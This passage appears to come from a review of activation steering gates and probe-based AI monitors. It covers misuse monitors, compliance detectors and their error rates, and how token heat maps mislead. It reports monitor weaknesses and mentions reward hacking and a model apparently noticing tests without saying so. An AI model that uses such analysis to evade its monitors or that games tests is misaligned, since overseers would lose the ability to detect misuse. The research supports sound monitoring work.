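*A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) tests random timing by adding the steering vector at each token with probability p. On Llama 3.1 8B with p = 0.5, this achieved more than 95 percent of the toxicity reduction that came from steering every token. After one angry chat message, the unmodified model continued with a swearing complaint about being depressed. Steering every token and steering at random both produced "im so tired of this" instead, even though the random choices did not depend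 on where the swear word would appear.

Suppose a developer had used a toxicity detector to choose that half of the tokens and achieved the same 95 percent. The detector would have done no better than a coin flip, even though a heat map of its scores would have looked like a convincing explanation. The result was less extreme for the other two targets, making neutral text fearful and making it sad. For those, random selection required p = 0.7 to reach more than 75 percent of the full effect, which left more room for a good gate to improve on chance.

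The same experiments show why the gate and the coin flip have to match in strength and number of steered tokens. The best strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, so a gate with a newly tuned strength could beat a coin flip with an old strength, regardless of the gate's timing. Eshraghi and colleagues also tried steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens, in a random fraction p of the texts. At p = 0.5, the coin flip raised the probability of fear on Llama about twice as much as the 32-token window did, but it also steered many more tokens. When they equalized the actual number of steered tokens, whether the coin flip still did better depended on the task.

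### Steering the least aligned tokens

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues used the coin flip as the control for two gates of their own. Both gates read the direction that the system steers along. To build it, they ran a sparse autoencoder on 200 texts with a property such as toxicity and 200 neutral texts, chose the ten features whose average strength rose most, and combined their directions into one vector v of length 1. The score at token t is

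s_t = h_t · u

where u is v when the aim is to produce the property and −v when the aim is to suppress it. A high score therefore always means that the activation already points the desired way.

The simpler gate, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), is the threshold rule from the first section, which steers the lowest-scoring tokens. It treats a brief dip in the score exactly like the tenth low score in a row. The second gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), adds a short memory. It rescales the score to ŝ_t, in standard deviations from its usual value, and compares that with a target level s*:

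e_t = s* − ŝ_t

ē_t = (1 − β) · ē_{t−1} + β · e_t

p_t = p_0 + κ_p · e_t + κ_i · ē_t

The first line gives the current shortfall, and the second keeps a running average of recent shortfalls. The third gives the probability of steering this token, limited to between 0 and 1. Engineers call this rule proportional-integral control and use it in thermostats and cruise control. Eshraghi and colleagues set β = 0.2, which gives the running average a memory of about five tokens, with κ_p = 1.0 and κ_i = 0.2.

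These settings give the current token far more weight than the history. In an invented example, the shortfall is 0.3 and p_0 is 0.1. If the text was on target until the current token, ē_t is 0.06 and the probability of steering is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.012, or about 41 percent. If the shortfall has lasted for many tokens, ē_t is close to 0.3 and the probability is 46 percent.

Eshraghi and colleagues also proved that, for a range of settings, this feedback loop settles instead of oscillating. The proof uses a simplified model in which every push raises the next score by the same amount. In that model, all gates that steer the same share of tokens would produce the same long-run average score, so the proof can't explain why one gate would beat another or a coin flip. They say the proof does not predict how the gates rank, and they test the ranking by experiment.

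### The comparison at equal budgets

The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the same three targets: less toxicity, more fear and more sadness. They compared the two new gates with the coin flip and three other gates at the same budgets. Two of these other gates used entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. One steered where entropy was high and the other where it had just risen. The third steered tokens that the sparse autoencoder reconstructed accurately.

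Eshraghi and colleagues tuned each gate to its budget on separate prompts with steering switched on. Every push changes later activations and scores, so a threshold tuned on the unmodified model would steer too few tokens. On the test prompts, the share of tokens steered stayed within four percentage points of the budget for every gate.

CFP and CLABS changed behavior the most among the budgeted gates for both models and all three targets. At the smallest budgets, the change was two to three times as large as with the coin flip or the entropy gates. The differences necessarily shrank as the budgets grew, because all gates are identical when they steer every token. The entropy gates used the previous step's uncertainty, which may have put them at a slight disadvantage. Even so, their results suggest that uncertainty alone is a poor guide to where this steering works.

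A smaller experiment on Gemma tested the parts of CLABS separately, and every version steered half of the tokens. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| What decides the timing | Fall in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (coin flip) | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Recent history only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current token only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
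| Both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Without steering, the perplexity was 8.4. The full gate reduced toxicity twice as much as random timing and damaged the text less. Most of the gain came from the current token. Adding the history raised the reduction from 0.21 to 0.24, but each figure had a standard deviation of 0.02 across three runs, so the benefit of the history is less certain than the benefit of timing.

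Eshraghi and colleagues measured outcomes by running separate classifiers on the finished text. Using the gate's own score instead would have been nearly circular, because adding v to an activation changes that score by definition.

The comparison varied more than timing, however. After each push, a correction kept the activation's component along v between 0 and 40. On Gemma, the toxicity push had a strength of 35. As a hypothetical example, a token with a component of 30 would move by 30, down to 0, while a token with a component of 2 would move by only 2. (This ignores a second correction that restores the activation's length.) CFP selects tokens with large components, but the coin flip also steers tokens that it can barely change. Some of the advantage may therefore come from larger changes to the activations. The upper limit of 40 probably mattered less for fear and sadness on Llama,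 where the strengths were 3 and 2.5, and the informed gates led there too. A stricter control would match the total change to the activations as well as the number of steered tokens.

### An accurate probe that loses to random skipping

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a gate that controls when *not* to steer. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often interrupting it with a check that begins with a word such as "Wait". Many of these checks change nothing. Vitenko built a steering direction that makes Qwen3-1.7B continue with the solution instead. He used a pair of models to translate activations into text and back. He edited the text to predict an ordinary next step instead of a check, translated the original and edited versions back into activations, and averaged the differences.

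Adding this direction at paragraph breaks shortened the output by 45.8 percent on a test of grade-school mathematics, and accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points. On the hardest of five levels in a more difficult test, accuracy fell by 8.2 points, possibly because steering also removed checks that the model needed. A gate that predicted those checks could switch the steering off before they occurred.

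To train such a gate, Vitenko labeled each check by its effect on the answer. He stopped the model just before the check and again at its end, and forced it to answer both times. He labeled a check useful if the answer went from wrong to right, and redundant if the answer was already right and did not change. In 1,000 solutions, 769 of 43,539 checks were useful (1.8 percent) and 18,026 were redundant (41.4 percent). Most of the others began and ended with a wrong answer, and 520 turned a right answer into a wrong one. The labels are approximate because a check labeled redundant may prevent a later mistake, and the model might have corrected a wrong answer without the check labeled useful.

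Vitenko then trained a linear probe to predict, at every paragraph break, whether a useful check was about to start. On new questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84. The gate triggered at the 10 percent of breaks with the highest probe scores, and each time it left that break and the next three unsteered. The control also skipped blocks of four breaks but started them at random. The gate left 27.8 percent of breaks unsteered, and the control left 28.2 percent.

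On 400 hard questions with four attempts each, the gate reached 86.75 percent accuracy and random skipping reached 87.75 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 2.69 points worse to 0.62 points better for the gate, so the gate may not have lowered accuracy, but it is unlikely to have raised it much. The gate saved clearly fewer output tokens, 20.1 percent compared with 29.5 percent for random skipping.

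### Why an AUROC of 0.84 was not enough

Useful checks are so rare that even a fairly accurate probe produces mostly false alarms. Vitenko did not measure how many of the gate's firings were correct, but his other figures allow a derivation. Of 150,501 paragraph breaks, 769 came just before a useful check, or about 0.5 percent. On solutions that the probe had not seen, the gate caught 36.6 percent of those breaks. For every 1,000 breaks, then:

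- about 5 come just before a useful check
- the gate triggers at 100
- it catches 36.6 percent of the 5, or about 1.8

Fewer than 2 of the 100 firings are right. The general formula is

share of firings that are right = (share of useful breaks caught × base rate) / firing rate

which gives 0.366 × 0.0051 / 0.10, or about 1.9 percent. Triggering at random would be right 0.5 percent of the time, so the probe is more than three times better than chance and still wrong about 98 percent of the time. These figures describe unsteered solutions. With steering switched on, the gate triggered slightly more often, at 12.1 percent of the breaks where the system could steer.

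AUROC does not reveal the problem because it does not depend on how many negatives there are. An AUROC of 0.84 means that a randomly chosen ordinary break has a 16 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen useful one. With 995 ordinary breaks for every 5 useful ones, about 159 ordinary breaks will on average score higher than a given useful one. If a developer labeled the breaks where this gate triggered "about to correct a mistake", the label would nearly always be wrong.

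False alarms alone don't explain why the gate did worse than random skipping, since random skipping produces even more of them. Counts averaged over 200 solutions per system show what else happened.

| System | Useful checks | Redundant checks |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.735 | 21.125 |
| Steering at every break | 0.115 | 1.255 |
| Random skipping | 0.24 | 2.91 |
| Probe gate | 0.48 | 7.595 |

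The gate preserved twice as many useful checks as random skipping, so the probe did carry real information, but it also preserved 2.6 times as many redundant ones. The gate often triggered at the start of a run of doubt, and leaving four breaks unsteered let the whole run continue. The probe seems to have detected when the model was about to check anything at all, which is easier than detecting when a check will succeed.

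Preserving twice as many useful checks also did not visibly improve accuracy. This is a reason to doubt the labels, because accuracy should have risen if every check labeled useful had corrected an answer that would otherwise have stayed wrong. But the count covers only 200 solutions, so chance could explain part of this result.

Other experiments by Vitenko kept the timing fixed and varied the direction. Random vectors of the same strength, added at the same kind of paragraph break, did not shorten the output and sometimes lengthened it. Reversing the direction at a quarter of the usual strength raised the number of paragraphs with signs of doubt from 28.7 to 53.2 per solution. The model's checking therefore depends on the direction that VERS changes, even though the probe was a poor guide to when to leave that direction unchanged.

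### What beating chance shows

CFP and CLABS passed the test that Vitenko's gate failed. To see what follows, let g_t be the effect of steering at token t, meaning the outcome with the push minus the outcome without it. If the effects of separate pushes roughly add up, then

advantage over chance = (average g_t where the gate triggers) − (average g_t over all tokens)

Both terms describe what the push does and don't depend on why the model would have written something toxic without it. Eshraghi and colleagues make a related argument about their results. They reason that the gates must be selecting tokens at which a push has more effect than usual, because the choice of tokens would make no difference if every push had the same effect.

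A gate can work better than random timing by selecting moments when a small intervention can change the output, without identifying why the model was likely to produce that output. After "you are such a", the next word could be an insult or a compliment, and a small intervention may decide which. In the middle of a long word, the same intervention may do nothing. But an insult could have been likely because of a hostile message several paragraphs earlier, which the gate never scored.

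Vitenko's measurements give some support to this picture, at least for mathematical reasoning. He fed 789 steered answers through the model again, with and without the pushes, and compared the probability of each token. For tokens right after a steered break, steering typically raised the probability by a factor of several hundred. For 99.1 percent of other tokens, the probability changed by less than 20 percent. Each push mostly changed the next token, and the rest of the answer differed because it continued from that token.

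The fear and sadness experiments make the distinction especially clear because the unmodified model was not misbehaving. Given the prompt "Let's be friends!!", it wrote as a food blogger from the Netherlands inviting people to follow along on social media. The gates triggered because this text did not express enough fear, and they still outperformed random timing. A heat map would have highlighted tokens in a cheerful post about cooking. Those tokens may have been good places to introduce fear, but the post contained no bad behavior for them to explain.

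The case is a little stronger for toxicity. As with the Assistant Axis, the system steers along the direction it scores, so the fall in toxicity is evidence that the output depends on the scored quantity. But steering every token provides the same evidence without a gate, and the comparison did not include steering along a random direction with equal strength. To find out why the model was about to write an insult, researchers would need to change a suspected cause in the unsteered model, such as the hostile message, and check whether the score drops and the insult disappears.

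### Copying what a prompt does

All the gates above steer where a person thought it should help: at tokens that point the wrong way, at uncertain tokens, or away from useful checks. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) instead measured where an ordinary written instruction changes the model and trained the steering to imitate that effect.

They asked a model to answer a question with an added instruction, for example to be sycophantic. They then gave the model the same question and answer without the instruction, and subtracted the activations in one run from those in the other. Because the answer is identical in both runs, the difference at each token is the change the instruction caused there. This change was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. The largest changes tended to occur at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could have become more or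 less sycophantic. These resemble the points where an intervention would be expected to work well.

Their replacement for the instruction is

new h = h + α · λ(h) · z

λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Here z is a fixed direction and α sets the overall strength. λ is a linear probe with negative values set to zero, so it controls both whether steering is applied and how strong it is. Training uses only answers where the instruction worked, and adjusts w, b and z until the steered activations match those the instruction produced.

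This gives λ a clearer meaning than most trigger scores. If the fit is good, a high value marks a token where the instruction would have changed the activation a lot. Heyman and Vandeputte tested the fit by measuring the remaining error as a fraction of the instruction's effect, so an error of 1 is no better than not steering the model. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, steering every layer came closer to the original instruction from layer 10 onwards than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did. Methods that steered a single layer had errors above 1 at that layer, although later layers partly corrected them.

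However, λ is fitted to a model that has been told to flatter the user, so a high λ on a word shows where that instruction changes the activations. When a model flatters a user without being told to, the cause may be different, and the training data contain no examples from which λ could learn it.

Varying the strength improved steering in several tests. Heyman and Vandeputte steered one layer of Llama-3.2-3B towards three character traits. At the same level of coherence, the trait score was 91.1 out of 100 with λ and 79.3 with a constant push. When they steered every layer, the constant push did about as well, and on this model it did slightly better when methods were compared at the coherence of ordinary prompting. They did not test random timing. A matched control would shuffle the values of λ among the tokens of each answer, keeping the direction and the total push the same.

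Heyman and Vandeputte's results on formatting instructions, such as writing without commas, show that effective steering and faithful imitation can conflict. They also trained versions of the gate λ to make the desired answer more likely, without requiring the activations to match. On Gemma 2 9B, steering one layer with such a version made the model follow 66.1 percent of the instructions, compared with 47.5 percent for the version that imitated the activations and 85.7 percent when the instructions were in the prompt. A single direction apparently could not reproduce what many of these instructions do.

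## Misuse monitors: what a high score on one word means

Companies that run AI assistants use probe scores to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. The gate in such a monitor passes a suspicious conversation to a slower, more careful check or blocks the answer, but it doesn't steer the model. Developers train these probes on verdicts about whole conversations or long passages, and many different patterns of word scores can fit the same verdict.

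### The monitors and their error rates

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a monitor that Anthropic built to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every token, using the activations of all layers. If the score crosses a threshold, a second language model that Anthropic fine-tuned as a classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two results:

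final score = 0.55 · (probe score) + 0.45 · (classifier score)

In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a second look, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic for refusal. At those rates, only about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have ended in a refusal.

The probe takes almost no extra compute because the assistant has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of a mid-sized model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The full system uses about a fortieth as much compute as their earlier design, in which a separate classifier checked every exchange. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the new system and found one high-risk weakness.

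*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes for detecting cyberattack requests in user prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A two-stage version uses the probe's score when it is very high or very low and sends the prompts in between to a language model. Using the language model 8 percent of the time gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini that draw on these findings.

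AI agents are harder to monitor because a session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. The probe caught 93.1 percent of the harmful passages in test sessions, compared with 72.7 percent for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text. Alfano and colleagues set both thresholds to flag about 5 percent of a difficult set of harmless sessions. The probe flagged 5.44 percent of new sessions of that kind and 0.56 percent of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. With 64 simultaneous users, monitoring slowed Beam's output by 0.6 percent when the probe had its own graphics processor and by 4.8 percent when it shared one.

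### One label for two thousand tokens

Cunningham and colleagues label each exchange as harmful or harmless, while Kramár and colleagues label each prompt. Alfano and colleagues have a language model divide each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. The language model then answers a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk. If its answers leave the verdict uncertain, the chunk stays unlabeled.

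Even these labels are coarse. The training set has 1,041,072 labeled chunks across 2.115 billion tokens, or about one label per 2,000 tokens. Labeling whole sessions would give one per 40,000. Alfano and colleagues had a good reason not to label single words. An agent often reasons about a harmful command before issuing it, and an alarm during the reasoning is useful because it comes early. If only the command were labeled harmful, training would penalize that alarm. It is also harder to identify which word is harmful than to identify an invented date.

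The size of the labeled unit affects what a probe learns. Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe twice, once with a label for each chunk and once with a label for each session. The chunk-trained probe was better at finding the harmful passages in all three matched comparisons, but the session-trained probe was better at identifying which sessions contained any harm. A developer who chose between them by session-level accuracy would therefore pick the probe that is worse at finding harmful passages.

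One example shows tokens in red where the score crosses the threshold. A user presents the destruction of a company's billing records as routine offboarding and asks the agent to overwrite a database with random bytes. Red tokens appear in the request, in the agent's reasoning, and in the command it issues, but not in an earlier harmless request. The highlighting is a very good guide to which passages deserve attention, but the individual red words are harder to interpret. The probe keeps a running memory of the session, so a high score on the command may partly carry over from the request. It also has separate thresholds for users' requests and the agent's replies, so the same score can be red in one and unmarked in the other.

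### Two heat maps with the same verdict

Suppose an exchange has three tokens with scores of 0, 0 and 6. A heat map would show one bright word. If the scores were 2, 2 and 2, it would show all three words in the same shade. The mean is 2 in both cases, so a probe that averages its token scores classifies the exchange the same way, and a label on the whole exchange can't be used to tell which pattern of scores is right.

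This can happen with an ordinary linear probe. Let the activations be two numbers per token:

h₁ = (1, −1), h₂ = (1, −1), h₃ = (1, 2)

The weights w = (2, 0) give scores of 2, 2 and 2, while w = (2, 2) gives 0, 0 and 6. The average activation is (1, 0), so the second weight changes the heat map but not the mean score. A developer can add any vector u to w without changing any verdict on the training exchanges, as long as u is at right angles to the average activation of each one. If the exchanges are numerous and varied enough, there may be no such u, but there can still be many vectors that change the verdicts very little.

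Other ways of pooling do distinguish the two profiles. Taking the maximum gives 6 for the first and 2 for the second. Softmax pooling is a weighted average that favors high scores:

pooled score = Σ z_t · exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_t / τ)

z_t is the score at token t, and a lower temperature τ gives more weight to the high scores. With τ = 1, the third token of the first profile gets 99.5 percent of the weight, and the pooled score is 5.97. With τ = 6, the pooled score is 3.46, and as τ grows it approaches the mean, 2. The second profile gives 2 at every temperature because all its scores are equal.

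These rules measure the height of the peak without recording its position. The profiles (6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 6) have the same maximum and the same softmax score. The profile (6, 5, −3) also has the same maximum, but its softmax score differs. Some of the probes Kramár and colleagues tested also learn a separate weight for each token, so a developer who wants a heat map must choose whether to show the scores, the weights, or their product.

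The training rule can also favor one profile. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. The table gives the loss for each profile when the exchange is labeled "harmful".

| Training rule | Loss for (0, 0, 6) | Loss for (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Label applies to the mean score | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Label applies to every token equally | 0.463 | 0.127 |
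| Label applies to the maximum | 0.002 | 0.127 |
| Label applies to the softmax-pooled score, τ = 1 | 0.003 | 0.127 |
| Label applies to every token, with softmax weights on the losses, τ = 1 | 0.006 | 0.127 |

The second rule favors the evenly tinted heat map, and the last three favor the one with a bright word. The exchange, the label and the model are the same throughout, so which heat map is favored depends only on the developer's choice of rule.

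Developers make that choice to improve accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues, who use the rule in the last row, consider two exchanges that open with the same harmless text, but only one turns harmful. If every token counted equally, the probe would do best by giving the shared opening a 50 percent chance of harm. The softmax weights make low-scoring tokens count for almost nothing, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless in both. Kramár and colleagues adopted maximum-based pooling because a short harmful request can disappear in the average over a long prompt. These are sound reasons, but they concern the verdict on the whole exchange, and the sharper highlight on particular words is a side effect.

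Smoothing also changes which words are colored. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one stray high score can't get an exchange flagged. If a single token scores 16 and its neighbors score 0, this average is 1 at that token and at each of the next 15. In use, they replace it with a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight. Kramár and colleagues include a version that adds half of the new score to half of the previous average. Scores of 2, 2 and 2 then become 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so a gate with a threshold of 1.6 would trigger at the third token although all three scored the same. A monitor may therefore trigger on a word simply because enough evidence had built up by that point.

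Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different random starting points varied a lot in performance, and they recommend training many and keeping the best. A developer who has done this could, with little extra work, compare the heat maps of the most accurate probes to find out how much of a heat map is arbitrary. If two probes agree on the verdicts but highlight different words, neither set of highlights reliably shows what the model represents at those words.

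### The word "bomb"

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probe scores to fine-tune models toward harmless and honest answers. Its labels are the coarsest of all, because every token used to train the probes gets the label of the whole answer. The word "the" is therefore labeled harmful when it appears in a harmful answer, and "bomb" is labeled harmless when the answer is harmless.

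After this fine-tuning, one model responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial by explaining that a "bomb" dish is an exceptionally tasty one and giving a recipe for chicken fajitas. The paper also reports a harmless completion in which the word "bomb" has the highest token score. Someone who saw only the highest-scoring word would conclude that the model was about to explain explosives.

A likely reason is that the word appears more often in harmful answers than in harmless ones, and a probe has to use the same weights for both. The high score may also reflect the word's usual meaning, which a model that reads "bomb" probably represents for a moment, even in a recipe. Neither makes the completion harmful, and the highest score in a text may be well below the threshold, as in the cake recipe. Replacing "bomb dish" with "fantastic dish" would test whether the score depends on the word.

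Another check is to search a large collection of ordinary text for the passages that score highest. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) used this check on a direction for reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score on a task. The company built the direction from simple code examples, yet one of the top passages was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. This is good evidence that the direction responds to the idea of gaming a measure, not just to some feature of the code. It doesn't show whether the model's own cheating depends on the direction.

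### A sentence classifier applied to each token

Some detectors that score individual tokens were trained only on complete texts. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one, SIREN, in *LLM Safety From Within*. They average a model's activations over a whole text, train a linear probe on the averages at each layer, and keep the averages with the largest weights, which they call safety neurons. A small neural network then uses these averages to classify the text. Across seven benchmarks, SIREN's average F1 score was 85.6 to 86.7, depending on the underlying model, compared with 70.7 to 83.4 for dedicated safety models built on the same underlying models.

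To monitor an answer as the model writes it, Jiao and colleagues apply the same classifier to the average of all activations so far. With x_t for the new token's activation and m_t for the running average,

m_t = m_{t−1} + (x_t − m_{t−1}) / t

The fifth token moves the average by a fifth of the difference between its own score and the previous average, and the five-hundredth token by only one five-hundredth of that difference. The same alarming word can therefore change the score sharply near the start of an answer and hardly at all near the end. A high score at token 500 is an average over the first 500 tokens, so a display that colors only the latest word makes it look as if that word alone produced the score.

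Jiao and colleagues support the streaming version with evidence about detection. On harmful reasoning text, it outperformed Qwen3Guard-Stream, a safety model trained with token-level labels, at every detection delay they compared. This shows that useful information is present early enough to act on. A deletion or ablation test would be needed to find out whether the harm originates at a high-scoring token. The name "safety neuron" isn't evidence of that either, since it refers to a large weight in a probe and not to any effect on what the model writes.

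### Does the score follow the request or the refusal?

A score at the end of a prompt could reflect how harmful the request is, or it could reflect the model's plan to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, separated the two, using 15 models and 38 ways of reading their activations. They write the score as

score = a · (judgment of the request) + b · (plan to refuse) + noise

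and call a monitor faithful to the extent that the first term dominates. This differs from Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, which concerns how the model produced its output, and the two can even conflict. If a model refuses, a score that follows its plan to refuse is a better candidate for explaining the refusal, but it is less faithful in the sense that Mishra and colleagues use.

Harm and refusal usually go together, so they looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. Each pair of models disagreed on at least 115. Suppose both models' scores depend only on the request. If model A's score ranks the prompts A refused above those it answered 70 percent of the time, then B's score must do the same for B's refusals only 30 percent of the time, because on these prompts B answered whatever A refused. The statistic

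(A's rate) + (B's rate) − 1

is then exactly 0. It rises above 0 when each score follows its own model's behavior. For the probability that a model's reply opens with a refusal, which is about as direct a measure of the plan as one could want, it was 0.45 on one set of prompts and 0.49 on another. The test has a blind spot, which Mishra and colleagues point out. Any part of the plan that all the models share would look like a judgment of the request.

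Scores read from the activations at the last token of the user's request were largely independent of the model's decision, and so mostly faithful. Scores read just before the reply began varied with that decision.

Mishra and colleagues then compared each monitor with the model's own refusals. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted how many harmful prompts it flagged. The test prompts were reworded versions of existing requests. The model refused 32 percent of the harmful ones, and monitoring the scores taken just before the reply flagged 44 percent. Monitoring the faithful scores, taken at the end of the request, flagged fewer than the model refused. At that position, an existing monitor called Latent Guard ranked harm less well in every model than a simple word-frequency classifier. Linear probes there did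 about as well as a classifier that was trained on numerical summaries of the text and had no access to the model's activations.

The 12-point gain just before the reply must come from harmful prompts that counted as answered. For a single model with these rates, the monitor would have to flag at least 18 percent of them (0.12 / 0.68). Many of these prompts did not get full answers. Mishra and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a reply that hedged, left out the harmful part, or refused in unusual words counted as an answer. Much of the monitor's apparent advantage therefore came from recognizing refusals that the phrase search had missed. This result gives little reason to expect the monitor to notice harm that the model itself overlooked.

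### Monitors that produce sentences

Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic also runs production monitors built on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but that the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Part of the motivation for using them is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less of it in the text to monitor.

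*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they pointed to cases where Claude apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

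That extra checking is necessary because training doesn't explicitly reward the descriptions for being faithful. A sentence such as "the user wants to damage the database" is easier to understand than a red word, and therefore more persuasive, but it too may describe information that the model never uses. Unlike a color, though, a description is something an experimenter can edit. Vitenko built his steering direction by editing such descriptions, and the same procedure could test a monitor's description of a particular conversation. An experimenter would remove the statement about damaging the database, rebuild the activation, put it back into the model, and see whether the harmful command still follows.

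### Why a monitor needn't explain anything

An operator who wants to block dangerous answers needs to know how many the monitor catches, how many harmless conversations it interrupts, and what it costs. The operator can measure all of this without knowing why any score was high. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a move in this direction, from reverse-engineering models completely to solving practical problems and measuring progress. OpenAI has used probes similarly on its internal agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the probes as the lowest layer of the company's monitoring, below reviews by other models and a human response.

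A probe that nobody can interpret may even add information that a readable monitor lacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and a text classifier together blocked more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two text classifiers together. Insisting on readable parts can also reduce accuracy. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) detected harmful text using single neurons whose role they could describe. These neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

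Good average performance can hide systematic mistakes. The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. In both cases the researchers found the problem by measuring errors on a particular kind of input. Such measurements, and a second check of the whole exchange, help a chemistry teacher whose question triggers the probe more than a display that marks the high-scoring word in red.

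## Compliance detectors: what happens when the rule is swapped

A probe can block requests for nerve agents without explaining anything. When a bank or hospital checks text against a written rule, however, an alarm is supposed to mean that the text breaks that particular rule, and staff may have to repeat that claim to a customer or regulator. The claim is unusually easy to test, because the alarm should stop if the rule is changed to allow the same conduct.

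Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, ran this test on their own probe and on several guard models, which are separate language models trained to judge text. Nearly all of them kept flagging the text after the rule was swapped.

### A score for breaking a rule

Each case contains a rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data, and a scenario describing what the company did. After a language model processes both, a probe called the Internal Compliance Score (ICS) projects the activation at the final token onto a difference-of-means direction, which points from cases that break their rule to cases that follow it. A high score means compliance, so a monitor would trigger on low scores.

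Most of the experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and cases from 20 domains, including European data protection, American health privacy and the policies of online platforms. The published cases state the outcome, such as a fine, so Sadhu and colleagues deleted that part. ICS then reached an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.749 for Llama Guard 3, a common safety classifier, and 0.697 for SIREN, the detector built from "safety neurons". The comparison favors ICS because it learned from examples in each domain, but 0.952 is still high. A developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the score measures compliance with the rule.

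### Deleting and replacing the rule

To find out whether the rule contributed anything, Sadhu and colleagues rebuilt the probe from scratch on altered cases.

| Text given to the model | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario with its own rule | 0.952 |
| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a shuffled rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from another domain | 0.955 |
| Rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

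Deleting or replacing the rule caused no significant drop in any of the 20 domains, while deleting the scenario caused significant drops in 19. A probe for health privacy breaches would have worked just as well with a cryptocurrency rule in front of every case. Two larger Llama models gave the same result, and two Qwen models showed small drops in 2 of the 20 domains.

This result doesn't show that the probe can't use a rule. The scenarios come from enforcement cases, and a company ignoring complaints for a year sounds like a violation under almost any rule. If the scenario alone is enough to determine the answer, even a detector that applied rules perfectly would do equally well without them. A stronger test would use cases where the answer depends on the rule.

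### Why changing only the rule is a flawed test

One way to test a compliance detector is to keep the scenario fixed and change the rule. For example, a company that keeps customer records for 400 days breaks a 90-day limit but not a 730-day limit. Sadhu and colleagues wrote 208 pairs of this kind, changing the rule from prohibitive to permissive. The original ICS direction scored 0.502 on them, which is chance. But when they trained new probes on these pairs, a small neural network reached 0.887, which suggests that the activations do contain the relation between rule and scenario.

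The prohibitive rule always goes with "violation" and the permissive one with "compliant", so a probe can learn to tell the two kinds of rule apart and ignore what the company did. Sadhu and colleagues matched the rules for length and tried to remove telltale wording, yet simple cues in the rule text still reached 0.71. The 0.887 is therefore an upper limit on how well the network related the rule to the scenario.

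Adding a second scenario doesn't help if the rule contains only one limit. Anyone who breaks the 730-day limit has also broken the 90-day limit, so no scenario can break the lenient rule while respecting the strict one. The crossed design solves this by giving each rule two limits, for two categories, and swapping them in the other rule. In an invented example:

- **Rule A:** delete customer records within 90 days and tax records within 730 days.
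- **Rule B:** delete customer records within 730 days and tax records within 90 days.

| | Customer records kept 400 days | Tax records kept 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule B | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario now appears once with each answer, so neither alone predicts the answer. The benchmark has 200 such sets of four, across eight domains. In one, a bank may apply simplified checks to dormant accounts below $1,000 or $5,000, depending on the type of account, and the balance is $2,500. A program computes every label by comparing numbers. A classifier based on word counts scored exactly 0.500 whether it had the rule, the scenario or both.

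A little algebra shows what the design rules out. Suppose a detector adds one number for how strict the rule sounds to another for how bad the scenario sounds:

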